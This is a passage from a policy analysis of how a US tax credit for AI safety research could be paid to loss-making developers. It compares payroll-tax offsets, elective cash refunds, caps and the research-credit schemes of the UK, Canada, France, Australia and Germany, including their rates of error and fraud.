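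Some companies also make the election without qualifying for it. Among 7,297 electronic returns with an election for 2023, TIGTA identified 40 companies whose receipts were too high to qualify. The IRS had allowed them $3.1 million of credits, of which they had used $1.4 million. TIGTA had warned in 2018 that the IRS had no process for catching such claims, and the IRS still had none. The cap keeps these sums small. Without it, a single mistaken claim for $100 million would be more than 30 times the credits allowed to all 40 companies.

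Employers also used the payroll tax system to claim the Employee Retention Credit, a larger program created during the pandemic. The GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2026) describes many improper claims, some of them from employers persuaded to apply by marketing companies that took a share of the money. An offset for a few dozen AI developers would involve far fewer returns, but the IRS would have to judge whether each developer's research concerned safety.

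### Wages and computing power

A payroll offset favors companies that spend more of their budget on salaries. Suppose two laboratories each spend $40 million on safety research and earn a $10 million credit, with no cap on the offset. One employs 100 people at $300,000 each and spends the other $10 million on rented computers. It owes $1.58 million a year in employer payroll tax, so it needs more than six years to use the whole credit. The other employs 20 people at the same salary and spends $34 million on rented computers. It owes $316,000 a year and needs almost 32 years.

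Setting the credit against payroll taxes favors a laboratory that spends more on wages over one that spends more on computing, regardless of which does better safety work. Training and testing large models takes a lot of computing power, and a developer that automates part of its research replaces wages with computing costs, on which it owes no payroll tax. A direct cash payment would treat the two laboratories alike.

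The offset applies to payroll tax on every employee, including sales staff and lawyers, so a developer with a large workforce can use a credit that a specialist safety laboratory doing the same research cannot. Once a developer has more credits than payroll tax, it also has a slight reason to hire people instead of renting computers, because each new employee paid $600,000 lets it use another $20,000 of credit a year.

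### Protecting the Social Security and Medicare trust funds

Social Security tax pays for retirement and disability benefits through two trust funds, and Medicare tax supports a third fund for hospital care. TIGTA warns that mistaken payroll credits reduce the money these programs receive, but this is less certain for Social Security. According to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, the Treasury deposits estimated payroll taxes in the funds and later adjusts the deposits to match certified wages. If the final amount depends on wages and not on the tax employers paid, the general budget already covers the cost of the credit.

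The Treasury does not appear to be separately reimbursing Social Security for the lost payroll tax. The Trustees' list of laws under which the Treasury has made up for such losses does not include the 2015 law that created the start-up election. According to the Trustees, all general-fund reimbursements to Social Security came to less than $50 million in 2025, far below the payroll credits companies claim in a year.

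A safety credit could require the Treasury to reimburse the trust funds from general revenue for the payroll taxes they lose. The 2011 credit for employing veterans did this, so it had no direct effect on Social Security's finances. Reimbursement also works on a much larger scale. In 2012, the Treasury paid the funds $97.7 billion, almost all of it to cover a temporary cut in employees' payroll taxes, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2013 OASDI Trustees Report*.

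Social Security's reserves fell by $160.2 billion in 2025, so a loss of $57 million from one developer's credit would equal about three hours of that decline. But the American Action Forum's *Highlights of the 2026 Social Security and Medicare Trustees Reports* (2026) describes projections that the retirement fund will run out by 2032 and the hospital fund by 2033. Without a reimbursement clause, opponents could say that Congress was taking money from pensioners to subsidize AI companies.

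Senate rules could also prevent the credit from offsetting Social Security tax. ARI hoped to pass its credit through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill cannot change Social Security unless 60 senators agree to waive the rule, as Deloitte (2022) explained. This may be why the Inflation Reduction Act applied the additional $250,000 of the start-up credit only to Medicare tax. If a safety credit could also offset only Medicare tax, the developer with 5,000 staff on $600,000 could offset $43.5 million a year instead of $100.7 million, and would need more than two years to use each $100 million credit.

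## Paying the credit in cash

If the government pays a credit in cash, the credit's value no longer depends on how much income tax or payroll tax the developer owes. Under the main US method, "elective pay", the claimant asks the IRS to treat the credit as tax already paid, and the IRS refunds whatever exceeds the claimant's tax bill. Congress created elective pay in 2022 for chip factories and clean energy, and a safety credit could follow either model.

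### From registration to refund

A company that wants the chip credit in cash goes through four steps:

1. Before it files its tax return, it registers each investment with the IRS and receives a registration number. The final rules in the Federal Register (2024) make this compulsory. According to Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.48D-0 Table of contents*, a number is valid for one year and the company can renew it.
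2. It puts the number on its return and elects payment. The deadline is the due date of the return, including any extension, and the choice is final. Under the rules for this part of the Internal Revenue Code, a company that leaves out the number gets no payment.
3. The IRS treats the credit as a payment of income tax, made on the original due date or the day the company files, whichever is later.
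4. The IRS subtracts the tax the company owes and refunds the rest.

The developer in the earlier example had $1 billion of income, a large stock of old losses and a tax bill of $42 million. It could use only $31.5 million of an ordinary $100 million credit that year. With elective pay, the IRS would count the whole $100 million as tax paid, keep $42 million and refund $58 million. The annual limit on business credits does not reduce the payment, and the developer does not have to use its older credits first. Profitable companies that have reached the annual limit benefit for the same reason.

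A developer that spends evenly through 2026 and receives its refund in the middle of 2027 still waits a year on average. At a 10% discount rate, its $100 million refund is worth about $91 million, an effective rate of 22.7%. That is slightly better than the 21.6% from an uncapped payroll-tax offset. A profitable company does better still, because it can reduce its quarterly tax payments in anticipation of the credit.

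### The chip credit and the energy credits

The chip credit, formally the advanced manufacturing investment credit, is in section 48D of the tax code. In 2025, Congress raised its rate from 25% to 35% for property that companies start using after that year, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit* record. Section 6417 allows elective pay for 12 energy credits, each with its own rate.

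| | Chip credit (section 48D) | Energy credits (section 6417) |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the credit | Building and equipping factories for chips or chip-making machines | Mostly clean power, clean fuels, carbon capture and the manufacture of energy equipment |
| Ordinary companies | Any company, apart from foreign entities of concern and companies expanding chip production in countries of concern | Only for clean hydrogen, carbon capture and the production of certain energy components |
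| Tax-exempt bodies | Not for their tax-exempt work | Yes, along with states, cities, tribal governments and rural electricity cooperatives |
| Time limit | Construction must begin by December 31, 2026 | Up to five years for an ordinary company, with no new elections for tax years that begin after 2032; no five-year limit for tax-exempt bodies |

OpenAI and SpaceX could claim cash under a safety credit modeled on section 48D, but METR could not. If Congress instead added the credit to the main list in section 6417, METR could claim cash but OpenAI could not. To pay both, Congress would also have to let ordinary companies claim cash, as it did for the hydrogen credit.

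Even with access to elective pay, a nonprofit evaluator that relies on grants could have little or no credit for the IRS to pay, because Section 41 excludes research that someone else funds through a grant or contract. To support such evaluators, a drafter would need to change that exclusion too, or provide for ordinary grants instead.

The five-year limit is a compromise between cash and a carryforward. A company that elects payment for its component credits gets cash for that year and the next four, and may not sell the credits during that period. It can leave the arrangement early but cannot then return. A developer that elected payment for a safety credit in 2028 would get cash through 2032. If it was still making losses after that, it would have to carry its later credits forward until it owed tax.

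Registration would also need to change somewhat. The IRS gives each chip factory its own registration number, but a safety team may work on dozens of experiments that share staff and computers. Giving each research program one number, with a list of its main projects attached, would be more practical than numbering every experiment.

### OpenAI's request for the chip credit

OpenAI has already asked for access to a credit that pays cash, although for buildings and machines rather than research. In a letter dated October 27, 2025, its chief global affairs officer urged the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to work with Congress to extend the chip credit to AI data centers, AI server production, the chip industry's suppliers, and grid components such as transformers and the specialized steel they need (Lehane, 2025). Lehane argued that this would lower the cost of capital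 and reduce the risk of early investment. He separately asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would have been among the largest beneficiaries because it planned to build $500 billion of data centers. A 35% credit on that whole amount would be $175 billion, nearly as much as the Joint Committee on Taxation expects the research credit to cost over five years. OpenAI's share would be smaller because the credit goes to the taxpayer that puts the property into use, and OpenAI rents much of its capacity from other companies.

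Lehane's paragraph on the credit does not mention elective pay, but it would have made a great difference to a company with OpenAI's losses. A $1 billion data center would earn a $350 million credit. If OpenAI used it as an ordinary credit in year 5, it would be worth about $217 million at a 10% discount rate. If OpenAI used only 20% of the credit before it expired, as companies in a similar tax position have done, it would save at most $70 million. With elective pay under section 48D, OpenAI could collect the full $350 million after filing its return.

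Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* notes that the letter requests no direct subsidy for OpenAI and is separate from a dispute over federal loan guarantees. But for a data center owner that pays no income tax, a credit with elective pay differs little from a direct subsidy, because it works much like a grant of 35% of the cost.

In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren called OpenAI's request highly concerning because the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Warren accepted that tax credits can support critical industries, but objected that taxpayers would carry the risk while executives and investors kept the gains. She asked the White House how it would share any benefits with the public.

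Andrew Leahey, the tax lawyer who later supported OpenAI's position on rented computers, opposed this request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). Leahey argued that data centers already receive state and local tax breaks and bring few jobs. Leahey would accept federal support only with conditions, including public reporting, revenue sharing with local communities, and repayment if the promised benefits do not appear.

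The objection about existing tax breaks is weaker against a safety credit, which would pay for work that mostly benefits the public. The $100 million in the running example is also tiny compared with $175 billion. But Warren's objection to paying a company with huge losses and wealthy investors would apply almost unchanged to a cash safety credit.

Congress has not granted the request. By August 2026, Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to extend the chip credit beyond its 2026 deadline. The pending bills to widen it covered chip-making materials and chip factories in space, according to Leddy, in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. Neither covered data centers. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill for a five-year extension on November 19, and it went to the Finance Committee, according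 to 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Unless Congress extends the deadline, construction that starts in 2027 will not earn the credit.

The part about grid equipment has made some progress through a separate bill. On December 1, 2026, two members of the House tax subcommittee introduced the Powering America Act, described in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Kelly, Beyer Introduce “Powering America Act” to Strengthen Nation’s Electrical Grid* (2026). The bill would add transformers and the steel used in them to an existing production credit, one of the three that ordinary companies can take in cash.

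Some proposals would instead raise taxes on data centers. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would stop companies from immediately deducting the cost of property in AI data centers, according to the Tax Foundation. Wyden supports the chip credit but has outlined a new tax on data centers in a Senate Finance Committee white paper (2026). In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) also calls the existing chip credit a data center subsidy and wants Congress to let it expire.

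In May 2026 the chip industry proposed something closer to a safety credit. It asked Congress to add chip design and other research to the section 48D credit, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026). Companies with no tax bill could then collect cash for research, which section 48D does not currently allow.

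### A $50 million cap compared with a half refund

A full refund gives every claimant the same subsidy per dollar of research and is the simplest to administer. It also sends the most money to the largest developers, so a legislator might cap each company's refund at, say, $50 million a year and let the company carry the rest forward.

Under the cap, the developer in the running example gets half of its $100 million credit in cash and carries forward the other $50 million. If it uses that $50 million in year 5, that part is worth $31 million, and the whole credit has an effective rate of 20.3%. If it never uses that part, the rate is 12.5%.

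The cap's main weakness, which those averages don't show, is that the cash gives the developer no added reason to run another experiment once it has reached the cap. It reaches the $50 million cap with its first $200 million of research, and any further experiment earns only a carryforward.

If the government instead refunds half of every credit, the developer still gets $50 million, and it also gets cash for each additional dollar it spends. But a small laboratory with a $1 million credit receives only $500,000, when it may need the full $1 million to stay open. Congress could refund the first $1 million in full and half of the rest.

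The table compares these designs using a 10% discount rate. It assumes that the developer uses any carryforward in year 5, and it ignores the wait for the refund. The estimates of extra research assume, as before, that a 1% fall in cost raises spending by about 0.5%.

| Design | Cash for the developer | Effective rate on all spending | Effective rate on the next dollar | Extra safety research | Cash for a laboratory with a $1 million credit |
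|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund | 0 | 15.5% | 15.5% | $35 million | 0 |
| Full refund | $100 million | 25% | 25% | $62 million | $1 million |
| Refund capped at $50 million | $50 million | 20.3% | 15.5% | $35 million | $1 million |
| Half refund | $50 million | 20.3% | 20.3% | $48 million | $0.5 million |
| First $1 million in full, then half | $50.5 million | 20.3% | 20.3% | $48 million | $1 million |

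For this developer, the capped refund produces no more research than a plain carryforward, even though it costs the Treasury $50 million in the first year. If managers ignore distant benefits altogether, the half refund still produces about $28 million of extra research, while the capped refund produces none.

A cap makes more sense if its purpose is to support small laboratories and limit what large ones receive, but $50 million is far too high for that. A $5 million cap would fully refund the credit of any claimant that spends up to $20 million. Congress would have to apply the cap to each corporate group as a whole, as it does with the start-up election.

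### Limiting the whole program and approving projects first

A cap on each company's credit does not limit the total cost, because the number of claimants can grow. Congress has sometimes capped a whole program. In 2009 it allowed $2.3 billion of credits for energy factories under section 48C of the U.S. Code, *Qualifying advanced energy project credit*, and in 2022 it added $10 billion. Some states are considering similar limits on their data center subsidies, according to the CBPP, a think tank that studies public budgets.

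A program with a fixed budget needs a rule for dividing the money when claims exceed it. Suppose Congress sets aside $500 million a year for safety credits and developers claim $800 million. If the IRS scales down every claim equally, each developer receives 62.5% of its credit, and the effective rate falls from 25% to 15.6%. Developers would not know the final rate when they planned their research. A first-come rule would favor large companies with tax departments ready to file on the first day.

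Before section 48D contained the chip credit, it contained a research credit for new medical treatments, which Congress created in 2010 and later repealed. Small biotechnology companies could take a grant instead of the credit, so they could benefit even if they were losing money. But Congress had limited the program to $1 billion, and so many companies applied that no project received more than about $245,000.

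Congress had the Treasury choose in advance which applicants would get the credit for energy factories. Under the 2022 rules, an applicant has two years to show that it meets the requirements, and then another two years to put the project into use. The Treasury must publish the name of each successful applicant and the amount of its credit. The same disclosure would be valuable for a safety credit, because the public could not otherwise see which developers claimed it or how much they claimed.

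Advance approval would also let an agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology examine safety research plans before any money goes out. The IRS has no particular ability to tell alignment research from work that mainly improves a product, and the two overlap. Registration alone does not provide this review, because an IRS number identifies a claim without confirming that it is valid.

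Section 48C's timetable would be far too slow for AI research, however. Researchers may abandon an approach within months, and a developer could not wait two years to learn whether an experiment qualifies. It might also hesitate to describe unpublished methods to an outside agency. In a workable version, the agency would review a developer's research program once a year, decide within perhaps 60 days, and leave the choice of experiments to the developer. Small laboratories could skip approval in exchange for a higher chance of an audit.

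### Excess claims

An invalid claim is a bigger problem when the government pays the credit in cash. The IRS can cancel a carryforward that the developer has not yet used, but it has to recover a refund that it has already paid, and a developer that has closed may have no money left to repay it.

For both the chip credit and the energy credits, a claimant that receives too much must repay the excess plus 20%. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, a company can avoid the extra 20% on the chip credit if it had reasonable cause for the error. Section 6417 has the same exception for the energy credits, and its repayment rule applies even to organizations that normally pay no income tax.

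If our developer received $100 million and the IRS later found that $30 million of it was for ordinary product research, the developer would owe the $30 million plus a 20% penalty, or $36 million in total. That penalty is a weak deterrent by itself. For each dollar of invalid credit, the developer gains a dollar if the IRS misses it and loses 20 cents if the IRS catches it. A company that cared only about money would come out ahead on average unless the IRS caught at least five in six such claims. Deliberate fraud carries heavier penalties, but a developer is more likely to claim the credit for hundreds of borderline projects, with a plausible reason for each.

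Raising the penalty would also discourage honest claims, especially by small laboratories that cannot afford a dispute. Clearer definitions and advance approval would do more good, because they settle doubtful cases before payment.

### Repayment once the company is profitable

Warren's objection suggests another condition, that a developer repay its refunds when it starts to make money. This would turn the credit into an interest-free loan. A developer that received $100 million now and repaid it in year 5 would gain only about $38 million in present value, an effective credit rate of 9.5%. An ordinary carryforward would be worth more to the developer, with an effective rate of 15.5%.

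The condition also favors the wrong companies. A developer certain to make profits soon would get the 9.5%, while one certain to fail would keep the full 25% because it would never have to repay. A developer with a 30% chance of permanent losses would get an expected rate of about 14%. A profitable rival that used its credit against tax would keep the whole benefit without repaying any of it.

Requiring repayment makes more sense when a company breaks the terms of the credit. A chip company must repay its credits if it substantially expands chip production in China within ten years. Congress could similarly recover a safety credit from a developer that never published the research or abandoned the Responsible Scaling Policy that ARI wants to require. The rule should apply equally to companies that used the credit to lower their taxes.

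### What a refund costs the budget

A refund costs the Treasury money as soon as it is paid, while a nonrefundable credit costs nothing until the company uses it, and nothing at all if it expires. Federal budget accounts reflect this difference. In the example of the developer that owes $42 million, they record $42 million of the credit as lost revenue and the $58 million refund as spending.

Congress normally judges a tax bill by its undiscounted cost over ten years. Suppose the developer earns a $100 million credit every year for ten years. Within that period, refunds paid one year later would cost $900 million, credits used five years later would cost $500 million, and credits used 12 years later would cost nothing. The eventual cost is $1 billion in all three cases. A sponsor who wants the bill to look cheap therefore has a reason to choose a nonrefundable credit.

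The extra cost of a refund depends on whether and when the company would otherwise use the credit. If the government borrows at 4%, a $100 million credit used in year 5 costs it about $82 million in today's money. Paying cash immediately costs about $18 million more but is worth about $38 million more to a developer that discounts at 10%. The refund is a good trade if the developer is sure to use its credits. If the developer would use only 20% of them, the refund costs the government over $80 million more than the credit would.

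Because the refund counts as spending, it would also be subject to sequestration, the automatic budget cuts that reduce some federal payments by 5.7%. A $100 million refund would lose $5.7 million. Congress protected the energy payments by raising the part that counts as spending by 6.0445%, just enough to offset the cut. A safety credit would need the same clause or an exemption to avoid losing money this way.

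Unlike most grants, tax refunds do not need a new vote of Congress each year, so developers could plan multi-year research around a refundable credit with more confidence. Congress would have less control over the total paid out, which strengthens the case for an expiry date or a program limit.

### Companies with large cash holdings

The most obvious complaint about a refundable credit, and one that voters may reasonably raise, is that it would send public money to companies that can raise billions from investors.

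Supporters can reply that profitable companies would receive the same subsidy without anyone calling it a payment. If Google earned a $100 million safety credit and had enough tax to offset, its tax would fall by $100 million, and the deficit would rise by as much as if the government had sent OpenAI a check for that amount. A nonrefundable credit gives Google a 25% subsidy and OpenAI 15.5% or much less for the same research. It favors the established company over its younger competitor, even though Google doesn't need the money more.

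This is a good argument for equal treatment, but not for subsidizing either company. If large developers would do the research anyway, paying all of them equally just wastes more money. Congress could treat them alike at lower cost by limiting the credit. A cap on refunds alone would leave Google with $100 million and OpenAI with $50 million in the first year. Capping every company's credit at $50 million, whether taken as cash or as lower tax, would remove that gap. However, neither company would then have any tax incentive to expand its safety research beyond $200 million.

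## How other countries pay research credits to loss-making companies

The UK, Canada, France, Australia and Germany all pay research credits in cash to some companies that owe no tax. Their rules are similar for small companies but differ much more for large ones. The table shows how much cash two loss-making companies, a small laboratory and a large developer, would receive for each 100 of qualifying research spending. The small laboratory has local owners and almost no revenue, and spends 4 million a year in local currency. The large developer, like the one in the running example, spends 400 million.

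| Scheme | Small laboratory | Large developer | When the cash arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK merged credit | 16.2 | 16.2 | Usually within weeks of the claim |
| UK enhanced support | 27.0 | Not available | Usually within weeks of the claim |
| Canada | 35 | 0, with 15 carried forward | After the company files its return |
| France | 30 | 11.25 | Within months for the laboratory, after about four years for the developer |
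| Australia | 43.5 | 0, with a credit carried forward | After the company files its return |
| Germany | 35 | 0.75 | With the next tax assessment |

The countries differ in which costs they count and in what a company gives up in return. Australia's credit replaces the normal deduction for research, so part of the 43.5 is an early payment for a tax loss the company could otherwise have used later. Even so, only the UK promptly pays a large loss-making company for every additional unit of research.

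### The UK credit, step by step

The UK merged its main research schemes for large and small companies for accounting periods starting from April 2024. The *Finance Act 2024* (2024) sets the credit at 20% of qualifying spending, so a developer that spends £400 million earns £80 million. The Act has seven payment steps, which come down to five for a large loss-maker:

1. The credit pays any corporation tax the developer owes for the year. This developer owes none.
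2. The tax authority, HMRC, holds back a notional tax on the credit. The rate for a loss-making company is currently 19%, according to TaxCalc's *How do I claim relief for Research and Development*, so HMRC holds back £15.2 million. The developer can use that amount against its own later corporation tax or pass it to another company in its group.
3. HMRC compares the remaining £64.8 million with a cap of £20,000 plus three times the company's payroll taxes. Anything above the cap becomes part of next year's credit.
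4. The credit pays the developer's other tax debts, such as value added tax. The developer may also give some of it to other companies in its group.
5. HMRC pays the rest in cash, as long as the developer is a going concern.

If the cap does not reduce the payment and the developer has no other tax debts, it receives £64.8 million. HMRC processed 90% of R&D claims within 40 days in 2024–25, according to BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*.

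The notional tax exists because the credit counts as taxable income. A profitable company pays 25% tax on an £80 million credit and keeps £60 million. HMRC's *Completing the CT600L page for research and development* explains that the deduction is meant to give loss-making companies the same net benefit. A loss-making developer first receives £64.8 million, but the credit also reduces its stored losses by £80 million, so it will owe £20 million more in tax if it later becomes profitable. The £15.2 million that HMRC held back covers most of that tax, leaving the developer with the same £60 million. If it never makes a profit, it keeps the £64.8 million.

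A refundable US safety credit would need a similar step if Congress also made companies reduce their research deductions by the amount of the credit. A taxpaying developer would then keep $79 million of a $100 million credit, because its smaller deductions would raise its tax by $21 million. A loss-making developer would receive the full $100 million, and its smaller deductions would raise its tax only years later, if ever. Withholding $21 million from the loss-making developer would leave both companies with $79 million in the first year.

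### Payroll, computing and contract research in the UK

The UK's payroll cap is much looser than the US payroll-tax offset, because it counts the income tax withheld from employees' pay as well as employer and employee social security contributions, and then triples the total. Suppose the laboratory in the payroll-tax example that has 20 researchers and spends most of its budget on computers had a budget of £40 million instead of $40 million. If each researcher earns £300,000, their payroll taxes come to about £3.5 million a year, so the cap is about £10.4 million. The laboratory's credit after notional tax is £6.48 million, which is below the cap, so the laboratory receives the full amount. Under an uncapped US offset, the same laboratory would need almost 32 years to use one year's safety credit.

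Many AI developers would not face the cap. Under HMRC's *CIRD140000*, a company is exempt if its own employees create or manage its intellectual property and if no more than 15% of its qualifying spending goes to workers and research from connected companies. The cap mainly limits claims by companies with little real activity in the UK.

The UK credit also covers the costs of AI research better than section 41 does. The Act lists cloud computing and data licences alongside wages, and it has no "primary user" test for rented computers. But the credit has restrictions on research that contractors carry out abroad.

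A UK company can also claim for research it does for a client that is outside UK business tax, such as a government body or a foreign company. A commercial evaluator in London, or a US developer's own London subsidiary, could therefore claim for tests it runs for the developer, if the tests count as research. Such a subsidiary often charges its parent its costs plus a margin, which gives it a taxable profit in the UK even if the group makes large losses.

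### Enhanced support for small research companies

Loss-making small and medium-sized companies that spend heavily on research can choose a more generous scheme. Research must make up at least 30% of total spending by the company and its connected companies worldwide, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief*. A company that met this test last year and made a valid claim can still qualify if it misses it this year.

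A laboratory that spends £4 million on research can deduct an extra 86%, which brings its research deductions to £7.44 million. If its loss is at least that large, it can give up £7.44 million of the loss in exchange for a payment of 14.5% of that amount, or about £1.08 million. HMRC does not tax the payment. The merged credit would pay the same laboratory £648,000.

Enhanced support pays the laboratory £431,000 more now, but the merged credit leaves it with £3.2 million of losses and £152,000 of notional tax to use later, which enhanced support does not. Together these are worth £952,000 at a 25% tax rate. At a 10% discount rate, a laboratory that is certain to use them within about eight years is therefore better off with the merged credit. If it estimates a 30% risk of never making a profit, that period falls to between four and five years. Enhanced support suits a laboratory that needs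 money now or may not survive.

### Size limits in Canada, Australia and Germany

Canada pays a 35% credit in cash on up to C$6 million of research a year, so a company can receive at most C$2.1 million at that rate. Private companies under Canadian control qualify, as have some Canadian public companies since late 2024 (Canada Revenue Agency, *SR&ED Investment Tax Credit Policy*, 2026). Other corporations, including those under foreign control, get a 15% nonrefundable credit that they can carry back three years or forward 20. The study of small Canadian companies discussed earlier is based on this system.

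Under the older test, the C$6 million limit falls gradually once a company's capital in Canada passes C$15 million, and reaches zero at C$75 million. Since late 2024, a private company has been able to choose a test based on its average revenue over the previous three years instead, with the same two thresholds. A new AI laboratory that has raised C$100 million and sold nothing would get no 35% credit under the capital test but would have the full limit under the revenue test.

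For a US safety credit, the right test depends on the purpose of the refund. A revenue test includes well-funded laboratories that are years from profit, while a capital test directs cash to companies that are short of it, which the evidence suggests respond most strongly to refunds.

Canada's credit also pays less cash for equipment. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Get an investment tax credit (ITC)*, only 40% of the credit on capital spending is refundable. A laboratory that spends C$100 on research wages receives C$35 in cash. If it spends C$100 on its own servers, it receives C$14 in cash and carries forward the other C$21 as a credit.

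Australia has a sharper limit, based on annual turnover. Under the rates that took effect in July 2021, a company with turnover below A$20 million usually gets a refundable credit of 43.5%. At A$20 million, the credit becomes nonrefundable and its rate changes. A loss-making company that spends A$10 million on research receives A$4.35 million in cash if its turnover is just below the threshold. If its turnover reaches A$20 million, it receives nothing until it owes tax. Affiliated companies combine their turnover, so a large developer cannot avoid the limit by creating a small subsidiary.

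Germany's research allowance pays cash to companies of any size, but it covers only up to €12 million of spending a year, the ceiling since January 2026. The rate is 25%, or 35% for small and medium-sized companies, so a large developer receives at most €3 million a year and the allowance gives it no reason to spend more than €12 million on research. The scheme also counts mainly wages, contract research and depreciation, with a flat addition for other costs, so a developer that rents a lot of computing power receives little for that expense.

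In Germany, a company first asks a certification office whether its project counts as research, and then claims the allowance from its tax office. A safety credit could divide the work the same way, with a technical body deciding whether a research programme concerns safety and the IRS checking the costs.

### France's delayed refund

France's research credit is 30% of spending up to €100 million a year and 5% above that, according to the French tax authority, DGFiP. In 2023, 29,720 companies declared €27 billion of eligible spending and earned €7.8 billion of credits, including smaller related schemes for innovation and for textile and clothing collections (MESRE's *Le CIR en 2023* (2025)).

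In France, a large company first uses the research credit against its tax for the year and the next three years, and the government then refunds whatever is left. For research done in 2026, the refund comes in 2030. New companies, small and medium-sized companies, officially recognised young innovative companies and companies in financial difficulty can ask for an immediate refund. The tax office has six months to decide, and the government wants it to handle two thirds of refunds in under three months, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Motifs de rejet des demandes de remboursement immédiat du CIR*.

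Companies entitled to an immediate refund may not be paid quickly. In 2025 Paul Midy, a member of the French parliament, complained that the tax office often rejected requests from eligible companies without giving a clear reason. The government replied that officials must check a company's status and the consistency of its claim before paying. According to a 2020 question in the Assemblée nationale, small companies could borrow up to 80% of their expected credit from Bpifrance, the state investment bank.

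For a US safety credit, a delayed refund would be a compromise between immediate cash and a carryforward. If a developer could not use any of a $100 million credit and the government refunded it after four years, the refund would be worth $68 million at a 10% discount rate, an effective credit rate of 17.1%. That is only a little better than the 15.5% for a carryforward used in year 5, but the developer would only have to stay in business to get the money, not make a profit.

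A certain payment date also makes the credit easier to borrow against, because a lender would be relying on a government payment and would not have to predict when an AI developer will owe tax. If the developer could borrow against the claim at 6%, it would raise about $79 million immediately, for an effective credit rate of 19.8%. The lender would still face the risk that the tax authority rejects part of the claim.

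A delay also makes the credit look cheaper in the federal budget. In the earlier example of a developer that earns $100 million of credits every year, paying each year's credits four years later would cost $600 million within the ten-year budget period, compared with $900 million if they were paid one year later.

France's lower rate above €100 million weakens the incentive for the largest developers. A developer that spends €400 million on research earns €45 million in credits, an average of 11.25%, but only 5% on each additional euro. Because it waits four years for payment, that 5% is worth about 3.4% at a 10% discount rate. The UK, by contrast, pays 16.2% on every pound.

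### Error and fraud in the UK small-company scheme

The UK's experience also shows that a cash credit can lose a lot of money to error and fraud. Its former scheme for small and medium-sized companies paid loss-makers up to about £33 for every £100 they spent on research. HMRC first estimated that error and fraud accounted for 5.5% of the scheme's cost in 2020–21. It then examined a random sample of claims and raised the figure to 24.4%, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimate for all research reliefs that year rose from £338 million to £1.13 billion.

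HMRC's later estimates are much lower. The 2021–22 figures below come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme*. The figures for 2023–24 onwards come from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

| Year | All research reliefs | Small-company scheme | Large-company scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
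| 2020–21 | 16.7% (£1.13 billion) | 24.4% | Not shown |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% (£1.34 billion) | About 25% | Not shown |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% (£759 million) | 14.7% | 3.3% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% (£493 million) | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| 2024–25 and 2025–26 | 5.3% (projection) | Not shown | Not shown |

The random audits found some non-compliance in around half of all claims, according to *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026). Many mistakes came from companies claiming for work that was not research or for costs that did not qualify. Specialist advisers made this worse by encouraging companies to submit doubtful claims, many of which HMRC did not check. One claim was for creating a vegan menu for a pub, according to notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*.

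The government responded with several changes:

- From April 2023 it cut the payment to most loss-making small companies from about £33 to £18.60 per £100 of research, but kept a higher rate for the most research-intensive ones.
- From August 2023 it required companies to claim digitally and submit a form with details of their projects and costs. HMRC's *CIRD181000* treats a claim without this form as invalid.
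- Companies that had not claimed in the previous three years had to tell HMRC in advance that they planned to.
- HMRC generally stopped paying credits to advisers on a company's behalf, and assigned more staff to checking claims.
- In April 2024 the merged credit and enhanced support replaced the old schemes.

Parliament made no major changes in 2025, according to HMRC's *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*. HMRC credits the reforms with much of the fall in error and fraud. However, the 5.3% figure is a projection, not the result of new audits. The UK's public auditor still considers the problem serious enough to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts (National Audit Office, *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*).

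The reforms may also have discouraged honest claims. HMRC cut its estimate of the small-company scheme's 2023–24 cost by about £920 million after it received more complete data. ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) suggests that the cut could partly reflect a fall in the number of small companies claiming, along with ordinary revisions and changes in how HMRC classified claims.

### Lessons for a credit with few claimants

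A safety credit would avoid the part of the UK's problem caused by the large number of claimants. If only a few dozen AI developers and laboratories qualified, advisers could not sell doubtful claims to tens of thousands of small businesses, and the IRS could examine every large claim. The closer comparison is the UK's large-company scheme, whose error rate in 2023–24 was less than a third of the small-company rate.

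Even that lower error rate, 3.2%, would cost $32 million a year on $1 billion of annual safety credits. The actual rate could be higher, because the line between safety research and ordinary product development is less settled than the definition of research. A large developer also has the staff to document claims well for work on the wrong side of that line, so good paperwork alone would not prevent overpayment.

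The UK's experience suggests that the IRS should collect a description of each research programme before paying and use audits to measure errors from the first year. HMRC's early estimate of errors was less than a third of what its random sample later showed. A random sample would not work well with ten or twenty large claimants, because one bad claim could dominate the result, so the IRS should audit all of them in the first few years and publish the total amount it disallows.

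French companies can ask for a ruling on whether a project qualifies before they claim. The scientific bodies that handle these requests have three months to answer, and the project is approved automatically if they don't. A deadline like this would protect a safety laboratory from a slow reviewer. But automatic approval would be risky for a $100 million programme, because an overworked agency could approve it just by missing the deadline. Limiting automatic approval to small projects would make more sense.

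### The global minimum tax

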